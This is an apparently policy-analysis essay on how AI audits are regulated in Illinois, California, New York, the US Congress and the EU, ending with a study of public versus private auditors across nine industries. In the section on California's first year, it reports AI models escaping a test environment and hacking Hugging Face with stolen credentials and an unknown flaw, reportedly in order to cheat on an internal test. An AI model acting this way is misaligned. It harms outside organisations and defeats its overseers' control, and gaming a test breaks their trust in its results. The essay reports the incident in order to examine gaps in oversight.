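In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license and oversee IVOs, as DLA Piper explains in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Large frontier developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year, and it would see unredacted records. The California committee notes that the federal centre would also receive the audit results, refer cases for enforcement and revoke the licences of IVOs that broke the rules.

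Under this draft, IVOs would judge whether a developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer had followed it, so an IVO could object to a limit of 60 hacking exercises. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom welcomes this as "an independent crash-test of the product" and adds that attorneys general could ask a court to stop a dangerous release. But car crash tests have fixed speeds and agreed measures of injury. Until the federal centre supplied similar standards, two IVOs could disagree about whether the same framework was adequate.

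Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026) lists the draft as under deliberation. Trahan's office has also published *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill text dated 22 July that defines a frontier AI framework in the same words as Illinois. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. A federal law could largely replace the Illinois audit, because the engrossed Illinois bill lets developers comply through federal rules that require equivalent audits.

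In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three arrive sooner. In an essay that the California committee quotes, he wrote that a model's release "should be blocked or reversed" if the model fell short of high safety standards. Under a framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay, independent evaluators would review each developer's risk report and publish their disagreements with it.

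The framework suggests that government explore licensing evaluators, and help fund them so that they don't depend on any one developer, but it doesn't require evaluators to have a licence. Without that requirement, the state can't remove a lax evaluator by revoking its licence, and the threat of revocation is the main thing that keeps private regulators honest in Hadfield and Clark's model.

Other states are moving more cautiously. Virginia's SB 384, now law, only directs officials to study the feasibility and effects of an IVO system, according to DLA Piper. The New York State Legislature's bill *A. 11636* would have a state office accredit verifiers and specify how much access developers must give them. The office could also temporarily bar a verifier's former employees from taking jobs at frontier developers.

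### Whether demand for audits produces standards

Critics of these laws object that if the state requires an audit without saying what a safe system is, auditors will certify whatever they choose to check. In Illinois, the developer largely decides what the auditor checks, by writing the framework, while in California the auditor proposes the methods and the state decides whether to accept the auditor. Under either law, the public may read a signed report as proof that a model is safe when it shows only that a company kept its own promises or passed one firm's tests.

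The usual reply is that standards come from practice, so waiting for them means waiting indefinitely. Anthropic made this case in a 2024 statement that the California committee quotes. The company wrote that it was not obvious what standards would be appropriate, and that the way to find out was "to prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it". Once companies must buy audits, auditors see many cases, and customers ask why two reports disagree. An overseer can then turn the best methods into common rules.

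Malackowski and Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, offer three precedents. In 1894, an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical products, which were burning down buildings. It became Underwriters Laboratories, now well known for product testing. Decades earlier, the Chicago Board of Trade had introduced standard grades for grain, so buyers no longer had to inspect every wagonload. After the 1929 stock market crash, Congress passed securities laws that built up a profession of independent auditors, but it did not itself decide which companies were sound.

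These examples show that institutions can create trusted inspection where little existed. But in the paper's account, someone first finds a way to measure the product and a profession then forms around that measurement, whereas Illinois has asked for the profession first.

The people in these examples could also find out when an inspection had gone wrong. Faulty wiring caused fires, a buyer could look at the grain, and a company with false accounts might collapse. An auditor who wrongly concludes that a model can't help with biological weapons may not discover the mistake for years, because such attacks are rare and investigators may not learn what part the model played. In the meantime, auditors could settle on a shared method simply because it is cheap and clients like it.

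The reply is therefore more convincing for some parts of an audit than for others. If auditors wrongly say that a company's network is secure, hired hackers can soon expose the mistake, and the next audit can improve. Repeated audits should also make it easier to tell whether companies follow their own procedures. They will help much less in deciding how dangerous a model must be before a company should withhold it.

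## The view that standards should come first

A developer that sells the same AI system in Illinois, California and Germany could face three sets of auditors, and one might pass a system that another fails. Supporters of putting standards first expect this whenever governments require audits before anyone has agreed on what to check. Companies would then pay several times for similar work, and a buyer comparing two reports couldn't tell whether the systems differ or only the audit methods do. These supporters think governments should put most of their effort into standards and let certification follow.

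According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a software trade association, objected that California's SB 813 and AB 1405 would create a state-specific regime while national and international standards were still developing, and might add to regulatory fragmentation. The objection is stronger against AB 1405, which from 1 January 2029 bars unregistered people from carrying out the audits it covers, than against SB 813, which does not require companies to use the approved auditors. OpenAI supported both bills but also wanted Congress to adopt national requirements.

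Some AI standards will always be under development, so the case for waiting depends heavily on how long the wait would be. The best evidence comes from the European Union, which built its rules for high-risk AI around standards.

### How the European system works

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two main groups of high-risk systems. The first is systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. The second is AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, where a failure could endanger people. The Act sets broad requirements for both groups, such as achieving "an appropriate level of accuracy".

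Since 1985, EU product laws have set essential requirements like this one and left the technical details to standards, according to a European Commission reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission asks a recognised standards organisation to write a standard, checks the result against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows this harmonised standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat its product as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may use another method, but must then show that the method satisfies the law.

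Once the rules apply, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to manage risks, document its training data and test the software's accuracy. It will then check its own quality management system and technical documents against the Act, sign a declaration of conformity, and put the CE mark, the European sign of conformity, on the product. No outsider has to examine the software before it goes on sale. Without a harmonised standard to specify which accuracy tests to run, the company must decide what "appropriate" accuracy means and then judge whether its software achieves it.

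Some systems need assessment by a notified body, usually a private organisation, that a member state designates to assess products. Among the sensitive uses, this requirement currently applies only to biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Even then, Article 43 of the Act lets makers assess their own systems if they have fully applied harmonised standards. A maker must go to a notified body if no such standards exist or if it has followed only parts of them. AI in regulated products follows the procedures of existing product laws, some of which also let manufacturers rely on standards instead of an outside assessor.

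When no standard exists, an outside examiner, called a notified body, must therefore assess face recognition but not hiring software. The rule for biometrics fits the idea that someone independent should judge a system when there is no agreed test, but the notified body has no agreed test either.

Public authorities are also responsible for some assessments. When police or immigration authorities are going to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also makes the Commission responsible for assessing systems that need third-party assessment and are supervised by its AI Office, before they go on sale. These include many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

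For most sensitive uses, however, the company checks its own system first. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) contrasts conformity assessments, which establish whether a system complies with a specification, with audits by researchers, journalists and civil society groups, which look for harm after the system is in use. The paper notes that the AI Act gives these outsiders no access to data, whereas the EU's law on large online platforms gives some access to approved researchers. Finishing the standards would not give outsiders that access, so they would still struggle to notice if a company applied a good standard carelessly.

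### If the standards don't arrive

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write its own technical requirements, called common specifications, if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. A company that follows these specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. A company that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission withdraws the specifications once a suitable harmonised standard is available.

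Common specifications would stop a deadlocked committee from holding up the law indefinitely. But they don't supply the missing knowledge, because Commission officials would still have to work out what counts as adequate accuracy or robustness. In the Omnibus, the European Union lists both common specifications and the standards they were supposed to replace as delayed.

### Three years of work

The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for the high-risk standards in May 2023, before lawmakers had finished the Act. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, missed its April 2025 deadline. It also missed the next one, which European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives as August 2025 and a presentation from the Council of the EU gives as August 2026.

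CEN-CENELEC published the first of the requested standards, EN 18286, in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it came into force as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The rest were still in development that month. The table shows the main ones, which Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government, lists by title.

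| Subject | Document | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, in three parts | Draft |
| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Draft |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |

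By July 2026 the committee had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more. But these documents include a report on the environmental sustainability of AI and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, neither of which would help an assessor decide whether hiring software is biased.

International standards are also incomplete. The AI committee of ISO and IEC had published 44 standards by July 2026 and had 48 in development. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems. The committee's series on testing AI systems and its guidance on designing conformity assessment schemes for them were still in draft.

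In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023. It helps organisations identify and measure risks but sets no pass mark. In 2025 NIST began writing "zero drafts", early texts that private standards bodies can turn into full standards. The first topics included testing and the documentation of models and datasets.

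Standards for general-purpose models, the kind most likely to help someone carry out a cyberattack, are further behind. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission instead refers developers to a code of practice, which helps them comply but doesn't give them a presumption of conformity. Meanwhile, the AI Office has legal powers to evaluate the models itself.

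### Why the EU postponed its rules

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Late standards were a main reason, but the European Union also cites missing guidance and the late creation of national authorities. It argues that these delays made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that proceeding anyway would have raised costs too much. It also warns that without guidance and standards, member states might interpret and apply the rules differently. The Business Software Alliance expressed the same fear of fragmentation in California.

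The Commission had proposed tying the duties even more closely to standards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the duties would have begun only after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, with up to six or twelve months' notice depending on the type of system. The Council and the Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates.

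Fixed dates give companies certainty. They also remove the incentive for committee members who dislike the law to delay it by working slowly on the standards. But the dates may arrive before the standards are ready. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, doubts that the extra time will help. Her paper *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and concludes that the EU has only gained time.

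The Omnibus also gives assessors a transition period. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, notified bodies for existing product laws can assess high-risk AI under certain conditions. After that, they need a designation under the AI Act. The law creates a list of codes for the products and technologies each body is competent to assess, so that a body competent to assess medical equipment, for example, can't assume it is also competent to assess the AI inside. The 18 months end in January 2028, about six months before the duties for such products begin.

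### Who protects the public in the meantime

A job applicant rejected by biased software in early 2027 can't rely on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Existing laws on discrimination, data protection and product safety still apply, but they mostly help after something has gone wrong, and the applicant may never learn that software caused the rejection.

A company that lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same design without certification until it makes a significant change to that design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and perhaps to put off improvements.

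Supporters of waiting can answer that a premature audit might protect applicants no better than no audit would. An auditor who used a poor test for bias would approve some unfair systems and give their makers a certificate to show in court. This danger is real, but it is a reason to make modest claims about what an audit has established rather than to forgo audits. An outside tester could find that the software ranked women lower than equally qualified men, even without a standard for how large a gap is too large.

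The Omnibus postpones some duties because standards are missing, but it also shows that the EU is willing to act without them. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans other systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material if they lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Union explains that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. Companies have no published pass mark for these safeguards, just as they have none for accuracy in hiring.

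The difference is partly urgency, but a prohibited image is also easier to recognise as a harm than bias in hiring. An investigator who gets a system to produce such an image has direct evidence of a failure, whereas hiring bias shows up only in statistics, and people disagree about which statistics matter. It may therefore make sense to wait for a standard when people disagree about how to measure a harm, but not when a single test can expose it.

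### Documents that take years, systems that change in months

More than three years passed between the Commission's first request and EN 18286, even though that standard covers quality management, a comparatively familiar subject. A standard for testing a particular kind of model could be out of date when published if it took as long. By then, developers might have trained their models on the test questions or given them tools that the drafters had not considered.

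Standards bodies can work faster by leaving corrections for a later version. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional procedure for the delayed AI standards. National members and stakeholders still comment on a draft, but if the result of this consultation is positive, the standard skips the usual formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee will address the comments in the next version, which it will start work on immediately after publication. Companies may therefore spend money complying with a text whose faults the committee already knows about.

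The Omnibus also directs the Commission to request further standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of existing product laws. These will build on the AI standards now in draft, so a delay to one draft may delay several of the new standards. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has also proposed a new regulation to replace the one that governs European standardisation as a whole.

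A standard can set requirements without describing the technology in detail. The one-watt limit for radio transmitters can remain in place through many changes of design because it applies to the power leaving the antenna. For AI, a standard might specify how testers should choose tasks, how hard they must try to bring out a model's abilities, and what they must report. A public body or publicly appointed laboratory could then replace the tasks every few months without revising the standard. Two auditors who followed it would still make some different choices, but readers could see where they had differed.

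That division of labour depends on people who continuously test new models and notice when the tasks have become too easy. A country that stopped all auditing until its standards were ready would have fewer such people.

### Whether a managed company makes a safe model

The standards so far mostly concern management. EN 18286 covers how a provider sets up and maintains a quality management system, including documentation and control over the AI system's life cycle. It gives companies a clearer way to comply with Article 17 of the Act, which requires such a system, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that it "changes everything". But the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements a standard covers, so a company can't use EN 18286 to show that its software is accurate or unbiased.

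ISO/IEC 42001 also does not set a maximum error rate or specify which dangerous abilities a model must lack. To obtain a certificate, an organisation needs a policy on AI, people responsible for carrying it out, procedures for assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits, and a way of correcting problems. ISO/IEC 42006 covers certifiers' ability to audit management systems, which is a different skill from finding out what a language model can do.

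Two companies could hold the certificate while setting very different limits on how often their medical chatbots may give dangerous advice, such as one conversation in a thousand and one in ten. If each company has a documented process for setting its limit, measures its performance and acts when it exceeds the limit, an auditor may find both management systems in order, even though a patient would be much safer with the first chatbot.

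Management standards are still useful. A company that records which version of a model it released, what tests it ran and who approved the release is easier to audit and can trace errors more quickly. Auditors can also agree fairly easily on whether such records exist. This part of AI auditing is therefore the closest to ready for private certification, as long as customers understand that the certificate describes the company and not the model.

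### Who may settle questions of value

Hadfield and Clark object that engineers on standards bodies settle questions of value without answering to voters, and this objection applies directly to the European drafts. A standard on bias must specify which differences between groups matter, and possibly how large a difference is allowed. A standard on risk management must address the Act's requirement that the remaining risk be "acceptable".

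Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman about the process in 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards, and that documents with legal effect should be as open as laws are expected to be. The group had asked who the experts in JTC 21 worked for, and the responsible Commission department replied that it held no documents showing this.

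In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission maintained that it keeps control of the important decisions. The legislature sets the essential requirements, and the Commission decides what standards to request and whether to accept them. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work as non-voting observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. After a standard is published, the Parliament or a member state can object to it, which may lead the Commission to restrict or withdraw its recognition. However, the drafting is private and based on consensus, and the Commission cannot interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements.

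The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, the Ombudsman said in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that the Commission should still make the process more open.

The Commission's defence works well when lawmakers have already made the political choice. If the law limited a machine's noise to a certain level, a committee could decide where to place the microphone, and officials could easily check that it hadn't raised the limit. The defence is weaker when the law requires only what is "appropriate" or "acceptable", because many thresholds would satisfy it. The Commission could reject a standard that was plainly too lax, but it would have little basis for choosing between two plausible ones. If the committee leaves the threshold to each company, the company makes the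 political choice instead.

Disclosing who employs the experts would help outsiders spot bias but wouldn't give the experts a mandate. It would be better for public authorities to set the thresholds themselves, as the FCC does for radio transmitters. The EU could do this through common specifications, on which member states' representatives vote, and leave the test methods to JTC 21.

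## The view that companies should disclose and government should check

A public authority needs evidence to decide where to set a threshold, and AI developers hold most of that evidence. Supporters of disclosure would require developers to share it before the government commits to a particular kind of audit. Developers would have to publish their safety practices, report serious incidents, and let staff warn the authorities without fear of dismissal. The government would check that the companies' statements were true and use what it learned to decide what to audit later. California has taken this approach since January 2026, and New York will start in January 2027.

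### Acting early or acting late

The fullest defence of this view is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. It describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that lawmakers who respond early may lock in ineffective policies, while those who delay may leave the public exposed to serious harm. For instance, if a legislature required every developer to test its models on one set of hacking exercises, the law would still require those exercises after every new model could solve them all. If the legislature waited for experts to agree on better exercises, there would be no rules in the meantime.

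They propose a law designed to produce evidence. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. It also gives public bodies the power to verify what the companies say. Two of the writers have since moved to organisations with a stake in such laws. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen is at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports.

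The "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote after Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, keep the ability to shut them down promptly, and undergo a third-party audit every year (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

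John Bailey reaches a similar conclusion in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. He thinks lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency, because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* adds that disclosure lets lawmakers base rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. This is a sensible way to learn from frequent, small failures, but it is less suited to biological attacks because the first one might be a disaster.

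### What the two laws require

California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the state rewrote in 2026 before it took effect. The two laws are similar in outline, and Illinois has since followed the same model and added an audit.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
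|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same |
| Who must publish a safety framework | Developers above a revenue threshold of $500 million a year | The same, and they must also register with the state |
| Who must report incidents | All developers of covered models | The same |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
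| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Under SB 53, a large developer must state in its framework which abilities it would treat as a catastrophic risk, how it would reduce the danger, and who inside the company is responsible. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that the framework must describe how the company protects its unreleased model weights. The developer must review the framework every year and, before releasing a new model, publish a transparency report that summarises the model's abilities, its intended uses and the results of any tests for catastrophic risk. The report must cover how far outside evaluators took part, but the law doesn't require the developer to hire any.

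According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", and developers need only explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The bill defines these risks much as Illinois does.

Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. These summaries matter because a company may use its most capable model for months before selling it. Incident reports are also exempt from public-records requests, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. From 2027 the Office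 will publish anonymised summaries of the incident reports.

An incident report can be very brief. The section of the law that Counsel Stack reprints requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. That is enough to alert an official, but an engineer probably couldn't work out from it what went wrong.

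Singer and colleagues identify several choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. One is which companies to cover, since a small company with a very capable model could fall below the revenue threshold and never have to publish a framework. Another is how much detail to demand. A company can hardly break a framework that promises only "appropriate" testing, but a very precise one may be out of date within months. Officials also need a way to sort incident reports, because the public can submit them too and a serious warning could get lost among minor complaints.

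### California's first year

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the system used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. The two models involved were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal test. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

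The state said that the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, although a disclosure law might seem designed to reveal this kind of event. Companies generally have to report loss of control or unauthorised access when it leads to injury or damage, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The public learned about the hack because OpenAI chose to announce it, and a company that kept quiet about a similar one might not have broken any reporting rule. New York's shorter deadline might not have helped, because New York's rule on loss of control also depends on death or bodily injury.

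In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, and it wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to seek changes to the law. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead, since smaller competitors would find the new safeguards harder to afford.

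By 30 September OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company for more details about its security, and sued it on 16 November. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and that its practices are a public nuisance. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack.

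Supporters of SB 53 can fairly call its narrow definition of an incident a drafting fault, which lawmakers can correct now that they have seen that it matters. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, instead thinks Newsom should have accepted the broader SB 1047. The year's events fit both views. They gave lawmakers the evidence that Singer and colleagues want, but the most important evidence reached the public although SB 53 did not require anyone to report it.

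### Judging a claim from a document

Even with a wider definition of an incident, officials would still depend on what companies write. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions", but that managing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated abilities and verified compliance.

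Suppose a developer reports that its new model solved 30 of 100 hacking exercises, below the developer's own limit of 60. The testers may have worked hard to bring out the model's abilities, or they may have stopped before giving it the software tools that would have let it solve 70. The report could look the same either way. An official who has only the report can check that it is complete and agrees with earlier ones, but can't tell whether the model is below the limit.

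Defenders reply that the law punishes false statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages that risk, and whether it follows its own framework. Incident reports help officials check these statements. If a company claims that its test environments are secure and later has to report an escape, officials know that the claim was wrong and can ask whether the company had good reason to believe it. Employees can also report published statements they know are false.

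This reply works better against lying than against weak testing. The developer in the example has said nothing false, because its model did solve 30 exercises. Fines may not deter even a deliberate lie. The maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. If investigators catch one false statement in ten, the expected fine is at most $100,000, which is less than Brundage and colleagues estimate even their most limited audit would cost. Lawsuits like Bonta's and the loss of customers' trust also discourage lying, but they too depend on somebody discovering the lie.

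Incident reports have a similar weakness. California requires companies to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, so a company that doesn't monitor its AI models closely will find fewer incidents to report. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, some companies prefer not to look. OpenAI's proposal for compulsory monitoring would help if someone checked the monitoring.

Whistleblowers may fill part of the gap, but late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group it protects, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees whom it accused of sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One had been the company's contact for the outside organisations Redwood Research and METR during their reviews of the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information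 outside its established procedures. Even if that is right, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about what they tell an auditor.

### Who does the verifying

Singer and colleagues say this approach empowers government to verify companies' claims, while Americans for Responsible Innovation says SB 53 lacks a systematic way to do so. Both can be true, because California's Attorney General can investigate a company under suspicion, but the law does not require anyone to routinely repeat developers' tests.

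Giving someone that job would turn disclosure into auditing. An official needs internal records and staff interviews to find out whether a developer followed its own framework. Checking whether 30 out of 100 is a fair measure of the model's hacking skills requires access to the model and people skilled at drawing out its abilities. Those people could work for the government or a private auditor, so a state that starts with disclosure still has to choose between the two.

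Disclosure does make the auditors' task smaller, because it gives them specific claims to test. Tax authorities examine only some returns in detail, and taxpayers have a reason to be honest because they don't know which ones. A public body could likewise pick a few claims from each developer's reports and test them without warning. With so few companies covered, even a small team could check every developer each year. The team would still need to judge whether the developer's limit of 60 was safe, which it couldn't do from disclosure alone.

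New York is already building some of this capacity. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Large developers will have to pay charges that cover the office's costs, according to BillTrack50's summary of the amended law. In November the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the Act. The state also launched a research institute at Binghamton University to test advanced AI, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026).

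California may go further. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up the approval of independent verification organisations, and according to Moses the new deadline for the criteria is 1 May 2027. Under the state's next recommendations, published on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards instead of leaving companies to write their own, and would require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report more kinds of incident, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Gillian Hadfield, who had earlier proposed licensed private regulators with Clark, was one of the four outside experts who advised on the plan.

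Most of these recommendations would need new legislation. California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. The state would also have to write the baseline standards before anyone could test a model against them.

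## Whether uncertain risk calls for a public auditor: evidence from nine industries

Governments probably have reasons to audit even where standards exist. Aircraft makers work to hundreds of international standards, yet US officials still help to develop the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. In other industries, private firms do most of this work. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing arrangements to see which conditions accompany public auditing, and based their recommendations for AI on that comparison.

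### Nine industries and seven ratings

Eight of the nine cases are American. Three of these cover cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and the power grid. The other five cover aviation, life sciences (mainly medical devices), telecoms (radio devices), company accounting and finance (credit ratings). The ninth is the EU's system for large online platforms.

Public bodies take part in all three steps of an audit for nuclear cybersecurity, aviation, life sciences and online platforms. They take part in two steps for defence contractors. In the remaining four industries, they only help develop the standards.

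Stein and colleagues then rated each industry high, medium or low on seven conditions. They couldn't get direct figures for some of these, such as the average cost of an audit, so they used substitutes.

The study rates possible harm to outsiders using the most relevant emergency in the UK's 2023 National Risk Register, a government list that estimates the likelihood and severity of each emergency. It rates verification cost by how invasive the tests are, counting simulations and paperwork checks as low and experiments in real operating conditions as high. It rates the sensitivity of information by the strictest secrecy rules that apply to the product.

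Salaries serve as a proxy for specialised skills, and Google News results for public attention. The Herfindahl index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A score above 1,000 counts as high, and four companies with equal shares would score 4 × 25², or 2,500.

The study measured an industry's risk uncertainty by the total length of its ISO standards and the share still in development. An industry rates low on uncertainty if it has fewer than 2,000 pages of standards and less than half are in development. The reasoning is that greater risks call for more standards, that some of those risks probably remain undetected, and that young industries have more unfinished standards.

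The averages below use all seven ratings, counting low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3. The paper's own summary uses only six ratings each for nuclear cybersecurity (2.66) and finance (1.50). The industries with the most public involvement come first.

| Industry | Harm | Uncertainty | Verification cost | Sensitive information | Concentration | Skills | Attention | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
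| Nuclear cybersecurity | High | Medium | Medium | High | High | Medium | High | 2.57 |
| Aviation | Medium | Medium | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | 2.43 |
| Life sciences | High | Medium | High | Low | Low | High | High | 2.29 |
| Online platforms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Low | High | 2.00 |
| Defence contractors | Medium | Low | Low | High | High | Medium | Low | 1.86 |
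| Power grid | High | Low | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Low | 1.86 |
| Telecoms | Low | Low | Medium | High | Low | Low | Low | 1.43 |
| Accounting | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | 1.43 |
| Finance | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | 1.57 |
| Advanced AI | Low or high | Medium or high | Medium or high | Low or high | Medium or high | Medium or high | Medium | 1.7 to 2.86 |

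Aviation rates high on three of the seven factors: verification is costly because auditors test real aircraft and inspect sites, export controls restrict technical information, and a few companies dominate the market, with a concentration index of 1,030. The risk register lists a collision as significant, but with a likelihood below 0.2%, which Stein and colleagues treated as medium harm. Engineers' salaries of $113,000 to $128,000, the 11.8 million news results and risk uncertainty also rate medium. With high scored as 3 and medium as 2, the average is (3 × 3 + 4 × 2) ÷ 7, or 2.43.

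The four industries in which public bodies take part in every step have the four highest average scores. If the scores were unrelated to who audits, this would happen by chance once in 126 times. However, Stein and colleagues knew who audited each industry when they set the cut-offs, and they accept that the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary and depend on the cases they chose.

### From nine cases to a rule for AI

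Stein and colleagues drew a three-step procedure for policymakers from these cases. The first step is to decide whether an audit is critical. They consider an audit critical unless the risks are well understood and the test is standardised, and they recommend that a public body or a publicly appointed auditor conduct critical audits.

The policymaker then asks who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. Private auditors become more attractive when there are many audits and none involves sensitive information. Finally, the policymaker picks the kind of auditor that best combines the independence and resources the audit needs.

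Under this procedure, testing a Wi-Fi router is easily left to a private laboratory, because the possible harm is small, the test is standard and manufacturers release many devices. A test that fine-tunes a language model to see whether it could help attack a power station can't be left to a private laboratory, because it fails at the first step. There are few such models, so a public body might be able to handle the volume, though Stein and colleagues think it could need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States.

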